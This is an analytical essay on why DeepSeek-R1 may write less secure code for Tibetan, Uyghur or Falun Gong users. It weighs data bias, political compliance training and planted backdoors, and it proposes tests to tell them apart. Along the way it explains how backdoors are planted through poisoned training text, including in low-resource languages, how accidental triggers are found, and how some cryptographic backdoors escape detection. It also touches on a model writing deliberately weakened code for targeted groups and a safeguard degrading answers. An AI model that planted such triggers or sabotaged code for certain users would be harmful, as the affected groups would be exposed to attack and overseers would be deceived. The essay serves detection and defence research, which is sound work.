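Poisoned text in the training data may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean post-training, the gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6.

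Larger models kept less of this preference after post-training, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models ended up with stronger backdoors. The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Clean training is unlikely to contradict a memorised command that appears only with a trigger, but it may well change how a model talks about companies in general. A tendency to write careless code for some group seems more like the preference than the command. If so, it would be harder for an outsider to plant, though neither team tested this.

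Attackers may find it easier to plant backdoors through text in languages that have little of it online, because a given amount of poisoned text makes up a larger share of the training data in those languages. This could affect people who write their requests in Tibetan or Uyghur.

Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, for example in a programmer's note about a routine software change. When the trigger was the company's name, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the factual descriptions and only 3.2% with the conversations.

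News coverage might therefore create a trigger by accident. Since 2025, journalists have repeatedly reported that a Chinese model writes insecure code for Tibetans, and future models may train on those articles. Any effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, because the articles describe a general tendency, not an exact command. This is speculation, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing R1 with models trained on coverage of R1.

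### How researchers look for accidental triggers

The most detailed study of accidental triggers in code models is by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*. (They are not the team that studied saved preferences.) They examined six models on up to four tasks: detecting defects, finding a program that matches a search query, summarising a program in English, and repairing faulty code. Three small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, did all four tasks, with 12 target outputs between them. StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder only wrote summaries, with four targets. This gives the paper's 44 scenarios:

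(3 × 12) + (2 × 4) = 44

The sixth model, GPT-3.5, was tested separately through a smaller model trained to imitate it.

Chen and colleagues searched for triggers with a technique called trigger inversion, which starts from a wrong output and works backwards to an input that causes it. For a target output y, the search looks for a string t that minimises

L(t, y) = average over clean programs x of ℓ(f(x ⊕ t), y)

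Here x ⊕ t is the program with the string inserted, f(x ⊕ t) is the model's response, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the target becomes less likely. A low L means the same string pushes the model towards the wrong output in many programs.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) introduced the search tool as a way to remove planted backdoors. The tool starts with a random string and uses the model's internal calculations to find promising replacements for parts of it. It then inserts each candidate into the programs, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats.

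In one example, Chen and colleagues gave StarCoder a function that closes an item, and the model summarised it correctly. They then renamed one of the function's identifiers from `id` to `jupyter_eid`, which does not change what the code does, but StarCoder now described the function as opening a project.

Such flips were uncommon. The triggers for changing "close" to "open" worked on about 4% of StarCoder's samples. Across all the models and targets, triggers succeeded 1% to 22% of the time in summaries and 1% to 9% of the time in repairs. Success rates were much higher in defect detection, where the model only has to choose between two labels, though they ranged from 3% for one of CodeT5's targets to 74% for one of UniXcoder's.

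One of the search examples is more directly linked to security. For the query "Read credentials from file", a program with a hard-coded secret key ranked sixth in CodeBERT's results. When Chen and colleagues changed the identifier `path` to `filename`, the program rose to second, which might make a programmer more likely to copy the insecure code. Unlike `jupyter_eid`, `filename` is an ordinary name that appeared in 3.66% of the programs in the dataset, so users could easily trigger this effect without knowing.

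### How accidental triggers differ from planted ones

Chen and colleagues also planted backdoors in copies of the small models and compared them with the accidental triggers in clean copies. They measured how far each trigger moved CodeBERT's internal representation of a program, the list of numbers the model calculates at each layer.

| Measure | Planted backdoor | Accidental trigger |
|---|---|---|
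| Success in defect detection | Close to 100% | 3% to 74% |
| Movement in CodeBERT's first layer | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Movement in CodeBERT's last layer | 7.82 | 2.82 |
| Programs containing the trigger | Form a separate cluster in the deeper layers | Stay mixed with clean programs |

Training a model with a planted trigger gives it a strong, specific response to that trigger, which is visible in the deeper layers. An accidental trigger seems to work through the same features that the model uses for ordinary programs, so it produces no similarly obvious response there. These differences could help show whether a trigger was planted or accidental, but the internal measurements come from one small model on one task.

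Accidental triggers can also carry over from one model to another, though their effect usually weakens. They transferred best between models trained on the same dataset, but also worked to some extent between copies of one architecture trained on different programming languages.

Transfer through distillation was less reliable. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter model on GPT-3.5's summaries, searched the small model for triggers and tried them on GPT-3.5. They found no working trigger for one of the four targets. Triggers for two others worked on the small model but failed on GPT-3.5, and the trigger for the fourth worked on GPT-3.5 12% of the time. A shared trigger could help explain why CrowdStrike saw similar effects in R1 and a model distilled from it, but four attempts on a different task are weak evidence for this.

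### Where accidental triggers come from

Chen and colleagues attribute the triggers partly to bias in the training data. They measured how often each token in the code appeared together with a target word, then compared this share with the average for all tokens:

z = (token's share − average share) / standard deviation

They counted a token as biased if its z was above 3. All six search and summary triggers they list for CodeBERT contain at least one biased token. For example, `filename` had a z of 6.5 for the word "file".

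They then removed parts of the triggers to see which ones mattered. With the trigger `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, programs appeared on average 31% of the way down the search results. Without `filename`, they appeared 41% of the way down. Removing other parts usually had much less effect. But biased tokens on their own worked only slightly better than random ones, so the combination matters too. Changing seven training settings, such as the learning rate, made little difference.

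There is good evidence that data bias contributes, but it is less clear that all of these triggers are spurious. All six contain the target word or a close variant of it. A program that mentions `filename` probably does involve files, and a function with `Write` in its name may well write something. A person skimming the code could make the same mistake as the model. Chen and colleagues accept that the boundary between a legitimate clue and a trigger is not always clear.

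The search also finds strings that no programmer would type. CodeBERT labelled a defective program as safe when it contained `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, but "Choice" never appears in the dataset the researchers used for that task. Any thorough enough search may find strings that confuse a model, so finding one doesn't show that users will ever encounter it.

### Which defences worked

Chen and colleagues tried five defences designed for planted backdoors. The table averages their published results for the three small models.

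| Defence | Trigger success in defect detection | Trigger success in summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 9% |
| Activation Clustering, which removes unusual groups of training samples | 21% | 12% |
| KillBadCode, which removes training samples with unnatural tokens | 37% | 9% |
| DeCE, which limits how strongly the model learns from any sample | 42% | 11% |
| CodePurify, which removes suspicious tokens from the input | 16% | 6% |
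| Unlearning, which retrains the model against known triggers | 3% | 4% |

Defences that look for unusual samples had little success, probably because accidental triggers come from ordinary data. Only unlearning worked consistently. It trains the model on examples that reverse the link between the trigger and the wrong output. Unlearning mostly preserved the models' normal performance, although code search scores fell by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

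Unlearning can only remove triggers that somebody has found. The researchers used the same tool to find the triggers for retraining and for testing, so the test favoured this defence. They also built an improved search that found a wider variety of triggers, so the original tool had probably missed some. A developer who knew that "Tibet" was a trigger could retrain the model on good code for Tibetan clients, but might leave the same problem for a group nobody had thought to test.

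### What the study leaves open about names of groups

None of the four tasks involves writing a new program from a description. Repair comes closest, but it starts with existing code, and its triggers rarely worked. Every trigger was also the name of a variable, function or similar item in the code, whereas CrowdStrike put "Tibet" in an English system prompt. Chen and colleagues expect triggers to exist in comments and written requests too, because models process them as tokens in the same way, but they did not test this.

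The models were also much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder in this study had about 1 billion. They were about as susceptible to the triggers in summaries as the smaller models were, but this range of sizes is too narrow to say much about R1.

The success rates in summaries and repairs are not comparable to the gap of 4.4 to 8.2 percentage points for Tibet in CrowdStrike's test, though they look similar in size. Chen and colleagues searched for the strings that would confuse each model most, while CrowdStrike chose "Tibet" for political reasons. A word chosen without such a search should usually have a much smaller effect. Chen and colleagues' study makes it plausible that a model could learn a harmful trigger without an attacker, but it provides no evidence that the name of a group makes new code less secure.

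## Tests that separate the explanations

A missing login check looks the same whether it came from poor training data, a side effect of political training or sabotage. But these explanations make different predictions, such as which other words in a prompt should weaken the code and at what stage of training the weakness should appear.

| Cause | Size and sharpness | Related words and translations | Kind of flaw | Other developers' models | Training stage |
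|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Usually small and gradual | Depends on the text near each word in each language | Bad habits from public code, or general carelessness | Similar gaps where the data overlap | Already in the base model |
| Compliance training | Largest for the subjects the model refuses most | Most names for the same subject, in several languages | Missing parts, placeholders, careless mistakes | Other Chinese models, but few American ones | Appears after post-training |
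| Inferences about the user | Small, and varies with the user's apparent skill or background | Any wording that gives the same impression of the user | Simpler code with fewer checks | Models from many countries | Either stage |
| Surrounding context | Can be very large | No effect if the files stay the same | Copies of flaws in the files | Most models | None, since it lasts only as long as the context |
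| Serving system | Varies with the host, account or hour | No effect, unless a filter looks for the word | Anything from syntax errors to a weaker model's usual mistakes | Depends on the host | None, since it disappears with the original weights |
| Planted backdoor | Often large, with a sharp boundary | Whatever the attacker chose, and sometimes similar words | One exploitable flaw, repeated in working code | None, unless they share the poisoned data or weights | Whichever stage the attacker reached |

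These are tendencies, and a real gap may have several causes. An accidental trigger comes from training data but, like a planted one, can depend on an exact word.

The surrounding context and the serving system can't explain the results for DeepSeek-R1, because CrowdStrike ran the original weights and used the same tasks for every group. The other four causes remain possible.

### Changing the name

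The easiest test is to change the trigger and run the same coding tasks again. A researcher could replace "Tibet" with "Lhasa", with the Chinese word for Tibet, with a description that avoids the name, or with "Xizang", the name Beijing prefers in English. If R1 reacts to the subject, all of these should make its code worse. If the weaker code comes from associations in R1's training text, "Xizang" may have a different effect, because it appears mostly in official articles that describe the region favourably. If only the exact word "Tibet" makes the code worse, an accidental or planted trigger becomes more likely.

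A broad reaction doesn't rule out a backdoor, though. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored models with words the attacker had not used as triggers, and the models still gave harmful answers. An attacker can also choose a meaning, rather than a specific word, as the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai built a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books.

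The test also needs names that resemble the suspected triggers but have nothing to do with Chinese politics. For example, Bhutan is as remote as Tibet, and Russia has banned the Jehovah's Witnesses much as China has banned Falun Gong. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) pairs questions about Tibet with questions about Western Sahara, another disputed territory. For 29 of its 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not the parallel one. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) uses 120 pairs, including one that matches Tiananmen Square in 1989 with the Berlin Wall in the same year. The questions in both papers are political, but a coding test could use the same names.

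A second model makes the comparison stronger:

excess gap = (R1's rate for Tibet − R1's rate for Western Sahara) − (other model's rate for Tibet − other model's rate for Western Sahara)

Suppose R1's vulnerability rates are 27% and 24%, and an American model's are 17% and 16%. The gaps are 3 and 1 percentage points, so the excess gap is 2 points. Subtracting within each model removes the effect of mentioning a disputed territory, and subtracting the American model's gap from R1's removes any effect that "Tibet" has on models in general. Because this calculation combines four noisy rates, it needs about twice as many answers per prompt as a simple gap does.

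Ordinary wording may have little effect on security. *SecDrift* (2026) varied the industry mentioned in a coding prompt and tested a placebo phrase, and neither had a significant effect. The choice of model mattered more. Vulnerability rates ranged from 11.6% to 16.1% among models that reliably returned code. R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts, so the study provides little evidence about R1.

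Small tests can also produce false positives. When Frank screened 46 models with eight political prompts per condition, many seemed to treat Chinese subjects differently. With 32 prompts per condition, most of these effects disappeared and only a few Chinese models still stood out.

### Reading the flaws

The vulnerability rate combines many kinds of mistake, so the next step is to subtract each kind's rate in the matched baseline from its rate with the name. If the name adds a few errors of every kind, including code that doesn't run, the model is probably just performing worse. If nearly all of the increase comes from one exploitable flaw in otherwise good programs, someone may have designed it.

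A saboteur has reason to want the program to work, because customers are unlikely to use a payment page that crashes. R1's PayPal code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, which makes it a poor example of sabotage. The "Uyghurs Unchained" website is more suspicious, since it worked and had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the request. But the flaws varied, and R1 protected the passwords properly in some versions. CrowdStrike does not say whether the login check was missing every time. Models also often omit access checks when a request is vague, whoever the customer is.

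One test is who could exploit the flaw. A missing login check lets in anybody, including the Chinese government's rivals. A hard-coded password that recurred in hundreds of answers, or a hidden connection to a particular server, would benefit whoever knew about it and would be much stronger evidence of deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike reports that R1 wrote secret values into the PayPal program, but doesn't say whether the same values appeared elsewhere.

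The person who sorts the flaws shouldn't know which prompt produced each program. LLM judges are a poor substitute for a human, at least on political subjects, where Frank found that they reported evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

A careful attacker could defeat this test by training the model to make several common mistakes slightly more often, because a deliberate mistake, such as an unsafe database query, can look identical to a careless one.

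### Comparing stages of training

DeepSeek has released the weights from several stages of R1's development, so outsiders can look for the stage at which a gap appears. The first is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only pretraining. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from it using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. R1 started from the same base model, but DeepSeek also trained it on written examples and rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1-Zero therefore learned to reason without the stages in which political compliance training would most naturally have happened.

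If V3-Base and R1-Zero both write worse code for Tibet, the most likely cause is the pretraining data. If only R1 does, the cause is something in its later training. If R1-Zero does but V3-Base doesn't, that would suggest the reasoning itself is the cause, since R1-Zero had no political examples to learn from.

A base model doesn't follow instructions, so the researcher would have to give it the beginning of a program to continue, with a comment saying that the code is for a bank in Tibet. This format will change the baseline rate, perhaps by a lot, so each model needs its own matched baseline, and R1 should also complete the same unfinished programs.

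Finding the training stage narrows down the cause but doesn't establish it. Post-training includes much besides political examples, and an attacker could plant a backdoor at any stage.

Comparing successive models is less informative, because compliance can change form. Frank found that in one model family, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers moved to the most propagandistic end of the scale. Anyone who counted only refusals would have concluded that the developer had relaxed its censorship.

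### Reading the reasoning

If R1 wrote in its reasoning that a Tibetan customer should get weaker code, that would be strong evidence of a learned policy. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence against one, because a model's written reasoning often omits things that influenced its answer.

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference partly to its more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement. Even so, R1 didn't mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers the hint had influenced.

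Many affected answers in which R1 doesn't mention the influence would not show which explanation is right, because the answers aren't independent. R1 may mention some kinds of influence regularly and others never, and its reasoning is much less likely to mention a small shift in the probability of a quotation mark than an explicit hint. If the answers were independent and R1 mentioned an influence 39% of the time, the chance of no mention in 20 affected answers would be 0.61²⁰, or about 1 in 20,000.

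A mention doesn't prove influence either. R1 sometimes wrote that Falun Gong was sensitive and then planned the program anyway.

With open weights, a researcher can swap the reasoning between prompts as well as read it. R1 first reasons about a task for a bank, then about the same task for a bank in Tibet. The researcher removes any mention of the location from both texts, gives each prompt the other's reasoning, and has R1 write the final programs. If the program written with the Tibet reasoning has more flaws, they come from the reasoning. If the program written with the Tibet prompt has more, they arise when R1 writes the answer. This would test FDD's claim that the flaws enter after the reasoning ends.

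### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model calculates internally to try to tell two kinds of prompt apart. In nine open-weight models, Frank's probes perfectly separated political prompts from controls. Separation was also perfect for food and technology prompts, and even when the labels were randomly shuffled. Frank had 48 prompts and, in one model, 4,096 internal numbers for each, which is enough for a probe to find a rule that fits almost any labelling.

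In a better test, Frank trained the probe on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. The probe was right 93.8% of the time for a small model distilled from R1 and 99% of the time for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, using the best layer of each. The American model also recognises these topics, so recognition alone can't show that a model treats them differently.

To see whether an internal signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. Frank found the direction in which a model's internal state moves when a prompt is politically sensitive, then altered the state with the formula

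h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where h is the internal state, v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, and α sets the strength. Three of the four models then gave accurate answers to questions they had censored, while the fourth often substituted the wrong historical event. Changing unrelated directions did not have this effect. Frank describes the method as removing the direction, but that is strictly true only when α is 1. In the tests on Qwen3-8B, an α of 2 left most refusals in place and an α of 8 eliminated them. At 8, the formula reverses the signal and makes it seven times as strong, so the model may be responding to an opposite signal as much as to the loss of the original one.

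Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for political features without labelled examples. They trained a program to describe the internal states of two models using a shared list of features, with part of the list reserved for features found in only one model. Qwen3-8B had a feature linked to Chinese Communist Party positions. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. Meta's Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority.

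Jiralerspong and Bricken found a party-line feature in a DeepSeek model as well, but that model is a distillation of R1 built on Qwen3-8B, so the feature may come from Qwen. They make no claim about whether deliberate training or the data produced these features. They also found a feature related to Falun Gong in Qwen, but changing it had no consistent effect.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with planted triggers that made them continue English text in French or German. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch in language. Finding a feature in R1 that responds to "Tibet" would therefore not be enough to show that the feature causes the weaker code.

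In a test on code, the researcher would increase the party-line feature while the model writes an ordinary payment page, then reduce it while the model writes one for a Tibetan bank. If the first change adds security flaws and the second removes them, the feature is probably part of the cause. The feature should be one that is active during coding requests. In a small exploratory test on Qwen3-8B, *How Alignment Routes* found that the same keyword got different probe scores in different contexts, so the model may represent "Tibet" very differently in a question about protests and in a customer's address.

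### Scanning for unknown triggers

All of these tests start with a suspected word, whereas scanners are designed to find backdoors without one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a useful scanner can't assume anything about the trigger or the behaviour. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's scanner looks for three signs of how triggers affect a model internally and has a low false-positive rate. It relies partly on getting the model to reproduce poisoned examples memorised in training. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of such memorisation.

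Their own method compares the suspect with a reference model that they believe is clean. They train the reference to imitate the suspect's internal states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for groups on which the two still differ. The score for each group is

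z = (group's average difference − average for ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts

In eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85, within the normal range, in an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Haselhorst and colleagues call the censorship signals much weaker than those of any backdoored model. That is clearly true of DeepSeek but less so of Qwen, which scored 4.3 on their other measure of difference, compared with 4.8 for the weakest backdoor.

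Turning the Llama 2 base model into an assistant left no such signal on the Chinese topics, which suggests that post-training doesn't always produce one. But as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, comparing a base model with its finished version can't show whether anyone intended the difference.

The method has been tested only on models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than R1. It is also designed to detect behaviour that clearly distinguishes the suspect from the reference, so it might miss the effect of a word that raises R1's vulnerability rate by a few points.

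### Tracing the data and retraining

With R1's training data, researchers could look for the cause directly. They would collect every document that mentions Tibet close to code, scan the code for flaws, and compare it with code near other place names. Hundreds of near-identical programs that pair the name with the same unsafe function would suggest poisoning, especially if new accounts had posted them in the same week. A scattering of old, badly written projects would suggest uneven data. To show that either kind of document affected the model, the researchers would need to retrain it without those documents and see whether the gap in code quality disappeared.

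DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can search only public collections that probably overlap with it. They could find the uneven code there, but they could easily miss an attack, because a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for one.

Outsiders can run the opposite experiment, which is to give a clean model political training and measure its code. Qwen is a poor choice, since it may already have the associations under test. A better starting point is a model with public training data and no known Chinese compliance training. The researchers would make three copies:

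- The first learns to refuse questions about Tibet and Falun Gong or to answer them with the official position.
- The second gets the same number of refusals and stock answers about politically neutral subjects.
- The third gets ordinary helpful answers to the political questions.

All three copies then write code with and without the names in the prompt. If only the first copy writes worse code when the names appear, political compliance training can weaken code. If the second also writes worse code for its own subjects, learning to refuse may matter more than the political content. The researchers should train each version several times, because two training runs on the same examples can produce noticeably different models.

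Researchers could also invent a group, so that the model has no earlier associations with its name, and train the model to refuse questions about it. If the model then wrote worse code for that group, this would show that post-training alone can create a gap in code quality. None of this would prove that DeepSeek's training had the same effect, but the explanation would then rest on evidence instead of an analogy.

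### What the distilled model shows

CrowdStrike's most useful clue about the training stage is that a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, showed largely the same biases as R1, and often stronger ones, although CrowdStrike gives no figures. Meta pretrained this model as Llama, and DeepSeek then trained it further.

The distilled model never saw DeepSeek's pretraining data, and DeepSeek trained it only on written samples, without R1's final round of reinforcement learning. If it has the same gap, the gap requires neither direct exposure to that data nor that final round. The most obvious possible cause would then be the samples, particularly since DeepSeek used the same collection to train R1.

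But DeepSeek's pretraining data could still be indirectly responsible. DeepSeek's models wrote much of the collection, and their writing reflects what they learned in pretraining, so hostile associations from censored text could reach Llama.

Llama may also have had the gap before DeepSeek touched it. Meta's crawl of the web would contain some of the same poor code and propaganda. The missing comparison is therefore with the original Llama:

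| Original Llama | Distilled Llama | Likeliest source of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the same size | Gap | Meta's training, perhaps through shared web text |
| No gap | Gap only for politically sensitive names | DeepSeek's samples |
| No gap | Gap for many irrelevant phrases | A general loss of robustness from the extra training |

CrowdStrike may already have the answer. One of the Western models it tested was a popular 70-billion-parameter open model that doesn't reason. CrowdStrike doesn't name the model, but the description fits Llama. Its post gives the model's baseline rate but not its rates for Tibet or Falun Gong. FDD mentions small declines in Western models but gives no figures.

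The result counts slightly against a narrow backdoor that exists only in R1's weights. Such a backdoor would pass to Llama only if its effects appeared in the samples, and samples about mathematics and ordinary programming would rarely contain the trigger. But DeepSeek could have deliberately added poisoned samples.

### Which tests researchers have run on R1

| Test | Status for R1's code | Result |
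|---|---|---|
| Run the original weights | Done by CrowdStrike | Rules out an outside serving system |
| Same tasks with and without a name | Done by CrowdStrike, and on a smaller scale by Kroiz and Singh | A gap in the first case, no noticeable gap in the second |
| Paraphrases and translations | No known result | |
| Similar names without Chinese political meaning | Partly done, since CrowdStrike included the Islamic State | The largest reported effect |
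| Sorting the flaws by type | A few examples only | Both broken code and working but exposed websites |
| Base model against later stages | No known result | |
| Reading the reasoning | Reported only for refusals | R1 often planned the program before refusing |
| Probes, feature comparisons and steering | Only on political text, in smaller models | Some features control censorship |
| Scanning for unknown triggers | Only on a much smaller DeepSeek model | Little or no signal |
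| Tracing the training data | Not possible from outside | |
| Retraining a clean model on political data | No known result for code | |
| Comparison with a distilled model | Done by CrowdStrike, but without figures or results for the original Llama | A similar or stronger effect |

CrowdStrike could fill several of these gaps from the answers it already has by publishing the distilled model's rates, sorting the flaws by type and checking the reasoning behind flawed programs. Testing paraphrases and earlier checkpoints would require new runs, but the weights are public. A larger repeat of the basic comparison would be a sensible first step, because Kroiz and Singh saw no effect and there may be no difference to explain.

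### Backdoors that testing can miss

Even if R1 passed all of these tests, it could still contain a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the program's decision on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

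One of their methods can add such a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can create. The altered program checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes its answer when it finds one. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, a tester who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find any input on which the altered program behaves differently from the original.

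Someone who can read the program might notice the signature check. A second method withstands even that inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses, so tracing the data would not reveal the tampering.

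Attackers who can only poison data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that reach the model only through the labels, or outputs, that the attacker attaches to the poisoned examples. The training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the model's weights and as many correctly labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

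Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

This is less reassuring for R1 than it sounds. The defender needs examples that set off the backdoor and examples that don't, and must be able to tell them apart. That was easy with Kaneko's models, which printed a fixed sentence when triggered, but a flaw in a program for a Tibetan bank may have nothing to do with the word "Tibet". The limit also doesn't apply to a developer that can edit the weights directly.

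Undetectable backdoors are an unlikely explanation for CrowdStrike's result, because CrowdStrike found it using ordinary words in its prompts. An attacker who could hide a trigger behind a secret key would have little reason to use "Tibet". The theory matters more when a test finds nothing, because an undetectable backdoor could still be present.

### Evidence of intent

Tests can show what a model does and sometimes which part of its training is responsible, but investigators need other evidence to learn what the developers wanted. The strongest would be an instruction to weaken code for certain groups, or training examples that pair those groups with flawed programs, along with a record of who added them. Employees could explain what a set of examples was for. Internal test results could show that DeepSeek knew about a gap before it released the model. An email with the line "the model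 does badly on Tibet prompts, ship it anyway" would also show that the company knew about the gap, but not that anyone intended it.

Outsiders learned from Claude Fable 5's system card that Anthropic meant to weaken some of the model's answers through a hidden safeguard. If they had only noticed poor help with AI research, they would have had trouble telling a deliberate policy from an ordinary weakness.

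The case for suspecting DeepSeek anyway rests on motive and opportunity. Beijing has an interest in the computer systems of Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong organisations, and DeepSeek controlled R1's training and operates under Chinese law. A competent saboteur would make the flaws look accidental and leave no documents where foreigners could find them, so proof might never appear, and the targets would bear the risk while everyone waited for it. FDD argues that DeepSeek's biases, not poor training data, produced the flaws, and wants Congress to ban Chinese models from government devices and critical infrastructure.

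Motive and opportunity are good reasons to investigate, but they don't distinguish sabotage from a side effect. The same government pressure that might lead a company to sabotage code also leads it to censor political answers, and there is much better evidence that DeepSeek did the latter. Bayes' rule shows what further evidence has to do:

odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under sabotage / chance of the evidence under a side effect)

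Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, that the weaker code is deliberate sabotage. If worse code for Tibet is equally likely with or without sabotage, finding it leaves the odds unchanged. R1's frequent refusals of requests for Falun Gong should lower them, because a saboteur would want the group to accept the code, and a refusal sends the group to another model. If such refusals are half as likely under sabotage, the odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. These numbers are illustrative, and someone with a different starting point could reasonably remain suspicious. Finding the same secret password repeatedly in code for Tibetans would sharply raise the odds of sabotage.

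The invalid PHP and the large effect for the Islamic State are also hard to explain as sabotage of Chinese dissidents. The size of the gap is uncertain too.

A Tibetan charity can choose a model without knowing which explanation is right. An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one, so a credible risk of worse code is reason enough to test R1 carefully or use another model. Accusing DeepSeek of sabotage requires evidence about what its employees knew and intended, and none has become public.
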